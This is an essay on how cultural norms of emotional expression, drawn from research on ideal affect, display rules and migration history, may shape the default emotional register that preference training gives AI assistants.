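# Whose norms of emotional expressiveness get built into AI assistants

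## What an assistant's emotional register is, and the argument about whose norm it follows

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often congratulate, sympathize, apologize and encourage, with varying intensity. The *emotional register* of a reply is the kind and strength of feeling it conveys through wording, punctuation, emoji or voice. An assistant's *default register* is the one it uses when nobody has asked for another. Communities differ in how much feeling they consider appropriate in conversation, yet a single assistant may serve users in most of the world's countries. Critics and researchers have therefore asked whose norms the default follows, and whether the way companies train assistants favours some people's norms over others'.

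In September 2017, a screenshot of two voice assistants responding to the phrase "I feel sad" spread across the Russian-speaking internet. Google Assistant replied in English, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug." Alisa, the Russian-language assistant of the search company Yandex, replied, "No one said life was about having fun." Polina Aronson and Judith Duportail opened a July 2018 essay in the magazine Aeon with this contrast (reprinted in full in Philosophy Without Borders' *Philosophy Ripped From The Headlines!*, 2018). They attributed the difference to "emotional regimes", a society's rules for how its members understand and express their feelings. Ilya Subbotin, Alisa's product manager, told them that the assistant could not be "too sweet, too nice" because Russian users prefer some irony and a bit of dark humour.

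People wrote both lines in advance. Subbotin confirmed that the Yandex team had prepared Alisa's. Hmm Daily's *The Worst Thing We Read Yesterday* (2018) quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which Judith Shulevitz described the hug line as one of many responses programmed into Google Assistant. So the screenshot is evidence of what two product teams thought their customers would like, but weak evidence of what Russians or Americans do like. Two scripted sentences cannot support the essay's contrast between a Western "emotional capitalism" and a Russian "emotional socialism".

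The case also differs from today's in that each company was writing for a market it knew. Today's assistants mostly generate their replies in a manner learned in training. Alisa already did this to some extent. MIT Technology Review's *In Russia, There's an AI Helper That Makes Fun of You* reported that it relied less on scripts than on conversational text from the web. When a manner emerges from training, nobody may have chosen it, and its makers may think it neutral. Rune Nyrup, a Cambridge researcher whom Aronson and Duportail interviewed, made the same point about accents and languages: "What we call neutral is, in fact, dominant."

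### Valence, arousal and what carries them in text

Psychologists often describe feelings with the *circumplex*, a two-axis map that James Russell proposed in 1980. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. *Arousal* is how activated or calm it is, whatever its valence. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024) places happiness and sadness at opposite ends of the valence axis, with moderate arousal. It describes excitement as pleasant and activated, relaxation as pleasant and calm, distress as unpleasant and activated, and sluggishness as unpleasant and deactivated. Pleasant activated feelings are called *high-arousal positive* (HAP) states, and pleasant calm ones, such as serenity, are called *low-arousal positive* (LAP) states.

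Even specialists confuse the two axes. A rotated version of the map labels the diagonal from sluggish to excited "positive affect", which leaves out plain happiness and calm. LaRowe and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 140 empirical articles on affect. Over half of those that relied on the rotated map showed signs of misreading it, typically by assuming the label covers every pleasant feeling. The same mistake is easy to make with assistants, where a developer who asks for a more "positive" tone may well get a more excited one.

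Valence and arousal are separate by definition, but they are related in ordinary language. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words both tend to be high in arousal, which gives a V-shaped pattern. In *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024) scored social media posts with a lexicon that rates more than 20,000 English words for valence and arousal. They compared 2,191 American Twitter users with the same number of users of Weibo, a Chinese platform, matched for age and gender. The American posts were higher in arousal whether their content was pleasant or unpleasant. However, the Chinese lexicon was a translation that kept the English scores, so this method can't detect when a Chinese word is calmer than its English counterpart. The two platforms may also differ in ways that have little to do with national culture.

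Language models can differ in arousal while hardly differing in valence. *REGARD* (2026) compared how expressive and evasive models wrote about six categories of subject. The expressive models scored higher on arousal in every category, by 0.123 to 0.225. Their valence scores differed from those of the evasive models by no more than 0.04 for persons, events, countries and organizations, and by 0.067 for cultural symbols. Two assistants could therefore score the same on a test of positive sentiment and still seem very different to a reader.

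Readers notice an assistant's emotional register through small choices: intensifiers such as "so" and "absolutely", exclamation marks, emoji, praise, statements of feeling ("I'm thrilled for you"), and honorifics or other forms of polite address. How much each one matters varies from place to place. In Cho and colleagues' data, "awesome", "amazing" and profanity were associated with high arousal on Twitter, whereas Weibo users expressed much of it with emoji for applause and stifled laughter. Honorifics differ from these because they mainly signal respect or distance. Word lists miss honorific verb endings and rows of exclamation marks, so they can't fully measure register on their own.

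### One piece of good news, three replies

Suppose that a user writes, "I passed the exam I had failed twice." An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- Excited: "YES!!! You did it! 🎉 That is absolutely amazing, I'm SO proud of you!"
- Calm and warm: "I'm so glad. After two disappointments that must be a real relief. I hope you can take a quiet evening to enjoy it."
- Formal and reserved: "Congratulations on passing the examination. Please let me know if I can assist with your next steps."

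All three replies are pleasant in valence, though the formal one only mildly. *Warmth*, the friendliness and care a reply conveys, is separate from arousal. The excited and calm replies are both warm despite being far apart in arousal, while the calm and formal replies are close in arousal but differ in warmth. An assistant could also be excited without being warm, as in "Finally!!! Third time lucky!!! What's next???", which has plenty of energy but shows very little care for the person. Someone who complains that an assistant is "too much" might be objecting to its arousal, its warmth or its praise, and each would need a different remedy. How warm the formal reply seems probably depends on the reader too, since some people will take its distance as respect.

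Psychologists have studied the human version of this exchange as *capitalization*, which means telling someone about a good event to get more out of it. *Will you be happy for me* lists four common responses. Two undermine or ignore the news. The other two are an enthusiastic response that elaborates on the news and a quiet but attentive and interested one. *Communication, the Heart of a Relationship* (De Netto, Quek and Golden, 2021) reports that the first study of dating couples linked only the enthusiastic response to a more satisfying relationship and linked the quiet response to a less satisfying one. The paper's own survey of 139 Malaysians aged 18 to 30 found that both responses went with satisfaction, the enthusiastic one more strongly.

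This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Westerners simply want excitement and Asians want calm. Enthusiasm also came out ahead in Malaysia, and the result didn't depend on how much participants defined themselves through their relationships and groups. The study had no Western comparison group, and its participants were talking about romantic partners. Its categories also combine arousal with engagement, since the enthusiastic partner is both livelier and more curious about the news. The calm reply above dwells on what the result means to the user, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

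### How training gives an assistant its manner

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual stages of building an assistant. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. It can then continue a document but doesn't reliably answer a question. Developers next train it on example replies, which teach it the form of a helpful answer. They then collect *preference data* by asking raters to choose which of two or more replies to the same prompt they think is better. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Companies also write principles for how the assistant should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which can also guide training.

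The preference stage matters most to this argument because Lambert describes it as largely about style. One of the book's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one begins by acknowledging the stress. Neither is wrong, so a rater choosing between them must rely on a sense of how people should talk to someone who is worried. If most of the *rater pool*, the set of people whose judgements go into training, prefer the same style, the reward model will learn that preference as part of what makes a reply good.

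People other than raters can also shape an assistant's manner. Anthropic has used character training, in which the model produces replies and then ranks them itself against written descriptions of the traits it should have. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at the company, has described this as happening without human data. The rankings then depend on the judgement of the few people who write the traits, and on what the model has already learned about what, say, "thoughtful" sounds like. Lambert observes that character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026, so outsiders can't say how much of an assistant's manner comes from each source.

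### The argument in six premises

The suspicion that emotional technology carries its makers' assumptions does not depend on preference training. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, traced it to engineering convenience. Anyone who builds a machine to recognize or perform emotion has to begin with some psychological theory, and engineers tend to choose a theory that is easy to turn into code. Paul Ekman's scheme of six basic emotions, with its detailed manual for coding facial movements, suited them well and became a standard even for companion robots in Japan, where other traditions of designing for emotion were available. In the version that concerns language models, human judgement takes the place of convenience:

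1. Groups of people differ in their norms of emotional expression.
2. People apply those norms when they judge an AI's replies.
3. The judgements that developers use in training come from few groups.
4. Training turns those judgements into one default register.
5. The default register does not adapt to the user's language or country.
6. This is a fault worth correcting.

Premise 1 has a long record of research behind it and covers both *ideal affect*, the feelings people would like to have, and *display rules*, the learned norms about which feelings to show, to whom and how strongly. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but a person who expects restraint from a colleague may not mind exuberance from software. If that is common, a narrow rater pool would have little effect on the register even if premises 1 and 3 are both true. Premises 3 and 4 compete with other explanations. An excitable default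 could come from the web text used in pretraining or from a company's wish for a cheerful product, and in either case recruiting different raters might change very little.

Premise 5 is too strong if taken literally. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that models rated ideal HAP states higher when prompted in English (mean 4.52) than in Chinese (4.12). So language makes some difference, but English prompts often raised the scores for calm states too, which looks more like a general increase in intensity than a shift from one cultural ideal to another. These were also ratings of ideal feelings, and an assistant's manner towards a user might not change in the same way. Adaptation can also go in the wrong direction. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) instructed models to answer as members of particular cultural groups, and in several situations the models reversed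 the difference seen between the human groups. A more defensible premise would be that the default adapts too little or adapts wrongly.

Premise 6 is a value judgement, so measuring registers cannot establish it. Alisa's later history shows why it needs its own argument. In October 2017 the artist and activist Daria Chermoshanskaya asked the assistant whether it was acceptable for a husband to hit his wife, and it replied, "Of course." Yandex agreed that such statements were unacceptable and said it would keep filtering Alisa's language. When Aronson and Duportail asked again six months later, it replied, "He can, although he shouldn't." Subbotin told them that his team had to uphold moral standards even if everyone around them thought otherwise. The failure was in content rather than tone, but anyone who wants assistants to follow local norms of expression has to explain why those norms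 deserve deference when other local attitudes do not.

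## Ideal affect: the feelings people want to have

Much of the evidence that cultures differ in their emotional norms comes from asking people what they want to feel. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned to this question after years of looking for differences in what people actually feel. In *Investigating Culture and Emotion*, Tsai (2024) writes that she had expected Asian Americans to react less intensely than European Americans, especially to unpleasant events. She and her colleagues recorded heart rate, sweating and facial movements while people watched sad or amusing films and while couples discussed their conflicts. They found almost no differences in physiology, few in reported feelings and none in how people expressed unpleasant emotion. However, European Americans smiled more, even when discussing a conflict.

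Tsai's collaborator Brian Knutson suggested that people often fail to live up to their ideals, so culture might influence the ideals more than the reactions. Out of this came *Affect Valuation Theory*, which makes three claims:

1. Ideal affect differs from *actual affect*, the feelings people do have.
2. Culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect.
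3. Ideal affect guides people's choices and their judgements of others, whether or not they realize it.

The claim about judgements matters most for AI assistants. If people think better of someone who shows the feelings they value, raters comparing two replies may prefer the one that shows those feelings.

### How researchers measure an ideal

The standard questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, lists feelings from every part of the circumplex. Respondents rate each feeling from 1 ("not at all" or "never") to 5 ("all the time" or "an extreme amount"), once for how much they feel it in a typical week and once for how much they would ideally like to. Researchers usually average "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" into a high-arousal positive (HAP) score, and "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" into a low-arousal positive (LAP) score. The ideal ratings describe what respondents want to feel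 in their own lives in general. They don't measure which feelings respondents think other people should show, which is a matter of display rules, or how they think a machine should talk.

Raw ratings are hard to compare across countries because some groups favour the middle of a scale and others its ends. Suppose Ana rates "excited" and "calm" 5 and "dull" and "sad" 3, while Ben rates the first pair 3 and the second pair 1. Ana rates excitement two points higher than Ben does, but both rate it two points above the unpleasant feelings. Researchers remove such differences by *ipsatizing* the ratings, which means subtracting each person's average across all the items from each of that person's ratings, then dividing by that person's standard deviation. Ana's average is 4 and Ben's is 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so both get an adjusted excitement score of 1.

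If Ana really wants more of every feeling than Ben does, this correction hides the difference, because the adjusted scores measure only how much someone values a feeling relative to other feelings. For the same reason, the scores can't be used to tell whether a whole population wants a more emotional life.

### The 2006 studies and two decades of further data

In the first of two studies in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006), European American psychology students at Stanford valued excitement more and calm less than East Asian American students did, although the two groups reported almost the same actual feelings. The second study added students in Hong Kong, who valued excitement less and calm more than the European Americans did. Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either of the other groups.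 Tsai suspects their immigrant parents raised them with more traditional ideas than those current in Hong Kong.

In a later comparison from the same research programme, Tsai reports adjusted excitement scores of 0.69 for European American students, 0.45 for Hong Kong students and 0.08 for 80 Taiwanese Buddhist monks. Their calm scores were much closer together, at 0.73, 0.78 and 0.87. The excitement gap between the monks and the Hong Kong students was larger than the gap between the two student groups, so a way of life can matter more than nationality.

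*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best current test of the theory. It pools individual answers from 31,034 people in 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. Actual and ideal feelings correlated at only 0.44 for excitement and 0.28 for calm, which supports treating them as separate. The table gives ideal scores for the three groups that the theory makes predictions about, adjusted for actual feelings as well as other factors.

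| Group | Ideal excitement (HAP) | Ideal calm (LAP) |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| East Asian Americans | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| East Asians | 0.53 | 0.92 |

European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, with an effect size of *d* = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The tendency is real, but it's a poor basis for guessing what any one user wants.

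The calm gap reversed in the pooled data, with European Americans valuing calm slightly more than East Asians did (*d* = 0.15). All three groups valued calm more than excitement. So the popular contrast between Americans who want excitement and Asians who want calm is wrong about calm. European Americans also came to value calm more over the two decades. Tsai and her colleagues speculate that terrorism, financial crises, political polarization and social media may be reasons for this change.

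Culture made more difference to ideals than to actual feelings. For excitement and calm, the average gap between groups was 0.18 in ideal affect and 0.06 in actual affect, both of which are small. European Americans wanted pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones more strongly than East Asians did (*d* = 0.48), and East Asians were less averse to feeling dull, sleepy or sluggish (*d* = 0.51). These were the biggest cultural differences, and they had little to do with excitement. This suggests that constant cheerfulness in an assistant could divide users more than high energy does.

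### Where the ideals might come from

Tsai traces the excitement gap to two ways of dealing with the world: *influencing*, or changing one's surroundings to suit oneself, and *adjusting*, or changing oneself to suit one's surroundings. Influencing takes energy, while adjusting takes attention to the surroundings, which is easier when calm. American culture encourages more influencing and East Asian cultures more adjusting, so Americans should come to value excitement more and East Asians calm. In a survey of European American, East Asian American and Hong Kong students, differences in the wish to influence others fully accounted for the gap in ideal excitement, but differences in the wish to adjust accounted for only part of the gap in ideal calm.

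Tsai's group then tested the idea with experiments in which one person told another how to build a shape. Participants randomly assigned to give the instructions wanted to feel more excited and less calm at that moment than those assigned to follow them. In another version, participants waiting to start chose between a CD of stimulating music and a CD of tranquil music. In both the United States and Hong Kong, those about to give instructions were more likely to pick the stimulating CD, though European Americans picked it more often in both roles.

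Tsai also lists several manipulations that had no effect, such as prompting people to think in terms of "I" or "we" and framing a game as competitive or cooperative. She takes this as a sign that influence and adjustment are the specific causes. Trying many manipulations makes it more likely that one will seem to work by chance, but the influence and adjustment manipulation worked in more than one experiment. If the result is sound, the same person will want different feelings when directing others and when fitting in with them, and an assistant that relied only on a user's country would miss this.

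Children may pick up their culture's ideals from what they read. Tsai's team coded 2,610 facial expressions in best-selling picture books and found wider, toothier smiles and more vigorous activities in American books than in Taiwanese ones. They then had preschool children read either an exciting or a calm story. The story did not affect which smile the children wanted for themselves, and European American children were about four times as likely as the others to prefer the excited one. However, in every group, the exciting story made children more likely to see the excited smile as the happier one and to choose livelier activities for an ideal playground. It is reasonable to infer that a childhood of such books produces a lasting ideal, but nobody has shown this directly.

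Adults' ideals can also change, within limits. Americans randomly assigned to eight weeks of meditation classes came to value calm more than people in the control groups did, but they valued excitement as much as before.

### From wanting a feeling to judging people who show it

The smiles of political and business leaders are often cited in support of the theory, although they show what leaders display more than what the public likes. In official website photographs, American leaders were six times as likely as Chinese leaders to have an excited, open smile. Across 11 nations, legislators smiled more excitedly where students valued excitement more, and these ideals predicted the smiles better than a nation's wealth or level of democracy did. But 11 nations is a small sample, and local photographic custom could produce the same pattern.

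Tsai's team analysed 13,500 loan requests on Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to strangers. Lenders in nations that valued excitement more were twice as likely as those in nations that valued it less to lend to borrowers with excited smiles.

Of this work, the studies of doctors most resemble the use of an AI assistant. Tamara Sims and Tsai first asked Americans to choose between equally qualified doctors from written descriptions. One doctor promised vitality and "dynamic lifestyles", another "peace of mind", and a third was neutral. The more people valued excitement, the more they trusted and chose the first doctor, and the same was true of calm and the second. The doctors offered somewhat different goals as well as different manners, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

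In their next study, the researchers told adults with an average age of 56 that they were testing a website for virtual medical care, and randomly assigned each one an excited or a calm doctor. Participants completed a health assessment, watched the doctor on video, and received the same recommendations whichever doctor they had, such as a brisk walk after dinner. For five days they reported whether they had followed the advice. They followed it more on days when the doctor's manner matched how they wanted to feel, and they also thought a matching doctor was more trustworthy and knowledgeable. In a third set of studies, European Americans preferred excited doctors over calm ones more strongly than Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese did.

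Lucy Bencharit, Tsai and colleagues carried out similar tests with job applicants. Participants chose between candidates for an internship who presented themselves as excited, calm or, in some versions, neutral. The results were less tidy than the theory would suggest:

- Hong Kong participants chose the calm candidate over the excited one, both in a sample of the general public and in a sample of business students.
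- European Americans in the general public preferred the excited candidate, but European American business students chose the two equally often.
- Employees at a real American company preferred the excited candidate to the calm and neutral ones.

Some of those employees complained that the calm candidate "kept talking about being calm", although the researchers had scripted the excited candidate to talk about excitement just as much. People apparently notice an emotional register when it departs from their own ideal and overlook it when it fits. Raters drawn from one culture could therefore reward their culture's register while believing they were judging only the quality of the replies.

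Fewer studies in this literature examine how people judge short written messages. Birgit Koopmann-Holm and Tsai asked European Americans and Germans to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died, and to choose between sympathy cards with similar pictures. Some cards focused on the loss and others on memory and healing. A card focused on the loss was chosen by 36% of the European Americans and 72% of the Germans. The researchers attributed the difference to how much each group wanted to avoid unpleasant feelings. This difference concerned valence rather than arousal, and it arose between two Western countries, so it would also be wrong to assume a single "Western" register.

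Matching someone's ideal doesn't always help. When Tsai's group asked people to pick a leader, people's ideals mattered much less for an organization in crisis than for one that was growing. On Twitter, Japanese users mostly posted low-arousal content but were more influenced by excited posts from others. A company that tuned an assistant to provoke the strongest response might therefore move it away from what users value.

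### Latin America, East Asia and people who want both

Latin America is hard to reconcile with the theory that interdependent cultures value calm because it helps people adjust to one another. Psychologists usually class its societies as interdependent, yet warm and lively expression is a normal way to maintain relationships there. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Matthew Ruby and colleagues (2012) in which Mexicans favoured excited states while East Asians preferred calm ones. Interdependence alone can't explain both results. A defender of the theory could answer that the preference for calm depends specifically on adjustment, and that Latin Americans maintain their relationships more actively.

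De Almeida and Uchida (2021), in *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, gave the questionnaire to 54 Brazilian and 54 Japanese students. The Japanese rated calm (3.8) well above excitement (3.2), as in earlier studies. The Brazilians rated calm (3.9) and excitement (3.7) about equally, so the earlier finding that Latin Americans prefer excitement did not replicate. Both groups wanted about the same amount of calm and differed mainly in how much excitement they wanted.

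The same data fit poorly with the claim that culture shapes the feelings people want more than the feelings they have. The two countries differed most in how calm the students actually felt (3.1 in Japan and 2.5 in Brazil). But the samples were small, and the Japanese students were paid and answered in a laboratory, while the Brazilian students were unpaid and answered elsewhere.

A later study conflicts with Tsai's findings in Hong Kong, which supplied the theory's original contrast. In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* (2021), Sun, Hou and colleagues asked 244 students there and 253 in the Netherlands to rate emotions and to say how their society regarded each one. An emotion's perceived arousal predicted its social value much more strongly in Hong Kong (a coefficient of 0.251) than in the Netherlands (0.053). Hong Kong students thought their society valued triumph more,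 while Dutch students thought theirs valued peacefulness more. The researchers asked about society's view rather than personal wishes, which may explain some of the conflict. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with any simple rule that Hong Kong prizes low arousal.

"East Asian" is also a broad label. Tsai and colleagues predicted that South Koreans would value excitement more than their neighbours, because Christianity is more common in South Korea and the American military presence is large. The 2025 meta-analysis found differences between East Asian groups, although only 589 of its participants were in South Korea.

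Many people want both excitement and calm. Across the whole meta-analysis, the two ideals correlated at 0.40 in the raw ratings, though people who rate everything high will have inflated that figure. Calm also has a strong appeal in the West. When Delle Fave and colleagues asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries, including the United States, Norway and New Zealand, what happiness was, the most common psychological answer was inner harmony. This category included balance and acceptance as well as serenity, so it is broader than LAP, and the study had no East Asian sample for comparison. Still, a calm and warm reply would probably not seem foreign to Western users.

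### How far to trust the ratings

Tsai's laboratory produced much of this evidence, often with students as participants. The meta-analysis partly addresses these limitations. Half of the people in its cultural comparisons came from studies without Tsai as an author, and 45% came from non-university samples. The main results held across research teams, for both students and other adults, and in both published and unpublished data. Tsai had already acknowledged in *Ideal affect in daily life* (2017) that each group's average scores vary from study to study.

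The sample's narrow geographic coverage is a more serious limit for a question about products used worldwide. More than half of the meta-analysis participants took part in the United States and a quarter in East Asia. Tsai and colleagues list only one African country, Ghana, with 208 participants, and no South Asian countries. We can therefore learn little from the theory so far about what a very large share of the world's users want to feel.

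Response style remains a concern even after ipsatizing. To compare averages between groups, researchers need people with the same underlying ideal to give the same rating regardless of group. Only five of the 16 sets of feelings in the meta-analysis met that standard. The team attributed this to differences in how people use scales, and found a similar pattern of results with raw and ipsatized scores. That agreement is reassuring, but neither kind of score can rule out that "excited" and its translations name slightly different feelings.

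Ipsatizing also doesn't correct for the *reference-group effect*, which arises when people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A student in Hong Kong who wants more excitement than her friends do may give it a 4, and so may an American who wants far more in absolute terms but whose friends want just as much. The questionnaire can therefore understate or miss a difference between their countries. This could be why the Hong Kong business students were more likely than the Americans to choose the calm job applicant even though the two groups' ideal calm scores didn't differ. Tsai offers another explanation, that self-reports may not capture deeper preferences.

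Choices between concrete options, such as doctors, applicants or cards, largely avoid this problem. In *Quantifying the Value of Emotions Using a Willingness to Pay Approach*, Lau, White and Schnall measured the worth of emotions in money instead of on a rating scale. Money is a more concrete unit for people in different countries, although differences in wealth affect the comparison.

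## Display rules: how much feeling people think should be shown

What people want to feel doesn't settle what they think anyone should show. That depends on their display rules, a term that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced in 1969. Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, list six ways of managing an expression that Ekman and Friesen described. Someone who has just unwrapped a disappointing present could do any of the following:

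- Amplify: look more disappointed than they are.
- Express: look exactly as disappointed as they are.
- Reduce: let only a little of the disappointment show.
- Neutralize: show nothing.
- Mask: hide the disappointment behind a smile.
- Qualify: let the disappointment show, but smile at the same time.

An assistant's reply conveys feeling whether or not the assistant has any, so users could judge it by the same display rules they apply to people. For example, a user might welcome "I'm SO proud of you!" from a sister but find it excessive from someone they just met.

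### Showing, feeling, wanting and being polite

A person may prize excitement and still think it wrong to show it to a stranger, so display rules need to be studied separately from ideal affect. Sun and colleagues drew a related distinction when they asked students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands how "appropriate" and how "valued" 22 pleasant emotions were in their societies. The Hong Kong students generally rated the emotions as more appropriate than the Dutch students did, while the Dutch students rated them as more valued. Excitement was among the emotions that seemed more appropriate in Hong Kong, but the two groups didn't clearly differ in how much they thought their societies valued it. The questions didn't specify whether an emotion was appropriate to feel or to show, so they measure display rules only loosely.

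Display rules also differ from felt emotion. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which 50 Japanese and American undergraduates watched stressful videos. The two groups made a similar range of expressions. But when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. The simplest reading is that the videos upset both groups, but only the Japanese students had a rule against showing distress to a superior.

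That was one small experiment, and cultural differences in the expressions people actually make are often modest. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people everywhere produce emotional expressions in largely the same way, with some cultural variation in the details. At the 2004 Olympics, for example, athletes from different parts of the world reacted to victory and defeat with similar expressions. Perhaps display rules have little time to take effect in such moments.

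Politeness is different again, because it means showing consideration and respect, which doesn't require showing feeling. A hotel receptionist can be polite without showing any emotion, and old friends can show affection by insulting each other.

### A survey of 32 countries

Matsumoto (1990), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, proposed that these rules vary with a country's individualism (how far people put their own goals ahead of their group's) and its *power distance* (how readily they accept inequalities of power). The theory also distinguishes between *in-groups*, such as family and close friends, and *out-groups*, such as strangers. Matsumoto tested it by asking Americans and Japanese how appropriate various emotional displays were.

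In *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine reported a later, much larger survey of more than 5,000 people in 32 countries, with an average age of about 23. They used the questionnaire from *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2005). It asks what people should do when they feel anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise with each of 21 kinds of people, in public and in private. That makes 294 judgements, one of which might concern a female acquaintance in a restaurant. For each, respondents choose from the six ways of managing an expression, and the researchers combine the choices into an expressivity score. A score of 0 means showing nothing, and higher scores, up to about 1.1, mean showing more.

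Across countries, people generally thought they should show more feeling to in-groups than to out-groups, and they favoured some regulation of their feelings overall. People in more individualist countries tended to favour more expression than those in *collectivist* countries, where the group's goals carry more weight.

However, the country averages were not very far apart, ranging from 0.399 in Hong Kong to 0.523 in Zimbabwe, with the United States at 0.519. Some contradict familiar stereotypes. Italy (0.451), for example, scored slightly below Japan (0.464). A few samples were small, with only 53 people in Russia and 82 in Zimbabwe, so the exact order is not very reliable.

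Averages like these also don't show how much people in the same country disagree, which anyone thinking of setting an assistant's register by country would need to know first.

### Migration history as an explanation

Rychlowska and colleagues reanalysed the 32-country data to test a different explanation. For each country, they counted how many present-day countries its population's ancestors lived in as of 1500. The count was 83 for the United States and 1 for Japan. They reasoned that people who live among newcomers can't rely on a shared language or shared expectations, so they have to make their feelings and intentions visible. In a long-settled population, people already know roughly how others will react, so strong displays are less useful, and they may also disturb an established hierarchy.

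The number of source countries correlated with expressivity at 0.50, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation among country averages. Present-day ethnic diversity did not predict expressivity once the researchers controlled for migration history, which fits the idea that such norms take generations to form. When the researchers combined three measures of individualism into one index and tested it alongside migration history, individualism no longer significantly predicted expressivity. But that analysis covered only 23 countries, and the two factors overlap, so it doesn't rule out an effect of individualism.

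The table shows some of the 32 countries. The individualism scores come from Geert Hofstede's study of employees at a multinational company and run from 0 to 100.

| Country | Expressivity | Source countries since 1500 | Individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 0.523 | 3 | not available |
| Canada | 0.520 | 63 | 80 |
| United States | 0.519 | 83 | 91 |
| Nigeria | 0.506 | 3 | 30 |
| Brazil | 0.495 | 25 | 38 |
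| India | 0.495 | 3 | 48 |
| Mexico | 0.485 | 25 | 30 |
| Poland | 0.477 | 3 | 60 |
| China | 0.471 | 1 | 20 |
| Japan | 0.464 | 1 | 46 |
| Italy | 0.451 | 5 | 76 |
| Israel | 0.442 | 22 | 54 |
| Hong Kong | 0.399 | 3 | 25 |

Neither explanation fits Nigeria, which scored high on expressivity despite low individualism and few source countries. India and Zimbabwe also scored higher than the migration account predicts, and Israel scored lower. *Historical Migration Patterns Shape Contemporary Cultures of Emotion* (Niedenthal, 2019) cites Israel as a country that favours expression and India and Poland as countries that favour hiding it, but the published scores put Israel below both. A correlation of 0.50 allows many exceptions, so a country's history doesn't reliably predict its norms.

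Studies of behaviour also give the account some support. In one, researchers filmed 866,726 people in 31 countries while they watched advertisements. After adjustment for other factors, people from the countries with the most diverse ancestry smiled for about twice as long as people from those with the least. Because the advertisements may have been funnier to some audiences, Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*, used a Gallup poll that asked people in 142 countries whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. The answers had a correlation of 0.32 with migration history. They also found that people smiled and laughed more in American states with a longer record of immigration, so American norms aren't uniform.

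All of this evidence is correlational. Niedenthal acknowledges that the people who chose to migrate may already have been more expressive and passed this on to their descendants.

Niedenthal expects cultures to differ most in how people treat strangers, because close friends and relatives everywhere already know how to read one another. In a survey of 726 people in nine countries, those from countries with diverse ancestry were more likely to say that people smile to show friendliness and form bonds. Those from countries such as Japan, France and India were more likely to mention status-related motives, such as feeling superior. Niedenthal also cites research in which people in France and Poland took excessive smiling as a sign of insincerity or naivety. An AI assistant that greets every new user with delight could therefore seem friendly to someone in Toronto but insincere to someone in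 Warsaw.

More recent experiments suggest some caution about this conclusion. *Smiling across borders*, a study of how people react to happiness shown by immigrants, found that a smile made someone seem warmer by about as much whether or not they belonged to the observer's own group. Judgements of competence depended more on group membership. So people almost everywhere may see a friendly display as friendly, but differ in what else they infer about the person.

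### Collectivist does not mean restrained

*Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Cristina Salvador and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people in collectivist cultures keep their feelings to themselves, as the link with individualism might suggest. The first study compared 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions when talking with friends and family about four situations: succeeding in an exam or assignment, doing badly in one, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them.

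Eight of the emotions were social. *Engaging* emotions bind people together. The pleasant ones in the study were friendly feelings and closeness to others, and the unpleasant ones were guilt and shame, which can move people to repair a relationship. *Disengaging* emotions assert the self. The pleasant ones were pride and self-esteem, and the unpleasant ones were anger and frustration, which people feel when something blocks their goals.

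The Latin Americans were more expressive overall, and they expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, whereas the European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly. *Expressing Social Emotions* reports that both groups expressed pleasant engaging emotions, such as friendliness, more than pleasant disengaging ones, such as pride, though the gap was wider among Latin Americans. Both groups also expressed unpleasant disengaging emotions (anger and frustration) more than unpleasant engaging ones (guilt and shame), with a wider gap among European Americans. The European Americans' overall lean towards disengaging emotions must therefore come from the unpleasant ones.

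The differences also depended on the situation. Latin Americans stood out most for expressing closeness and friendly feelings when something bad had happened to other people, while European Americans stood out for expressing pride at their own success. Similarly, an assistant told that a user has passed an exam could reply "You should be so proud of yourself" or "Your family must be so happy for you." The first is about the individual and the second is about the people around them, but a test that scored only valence and arousal would not distinguish them, because they are about equally pleasant and equally excited.

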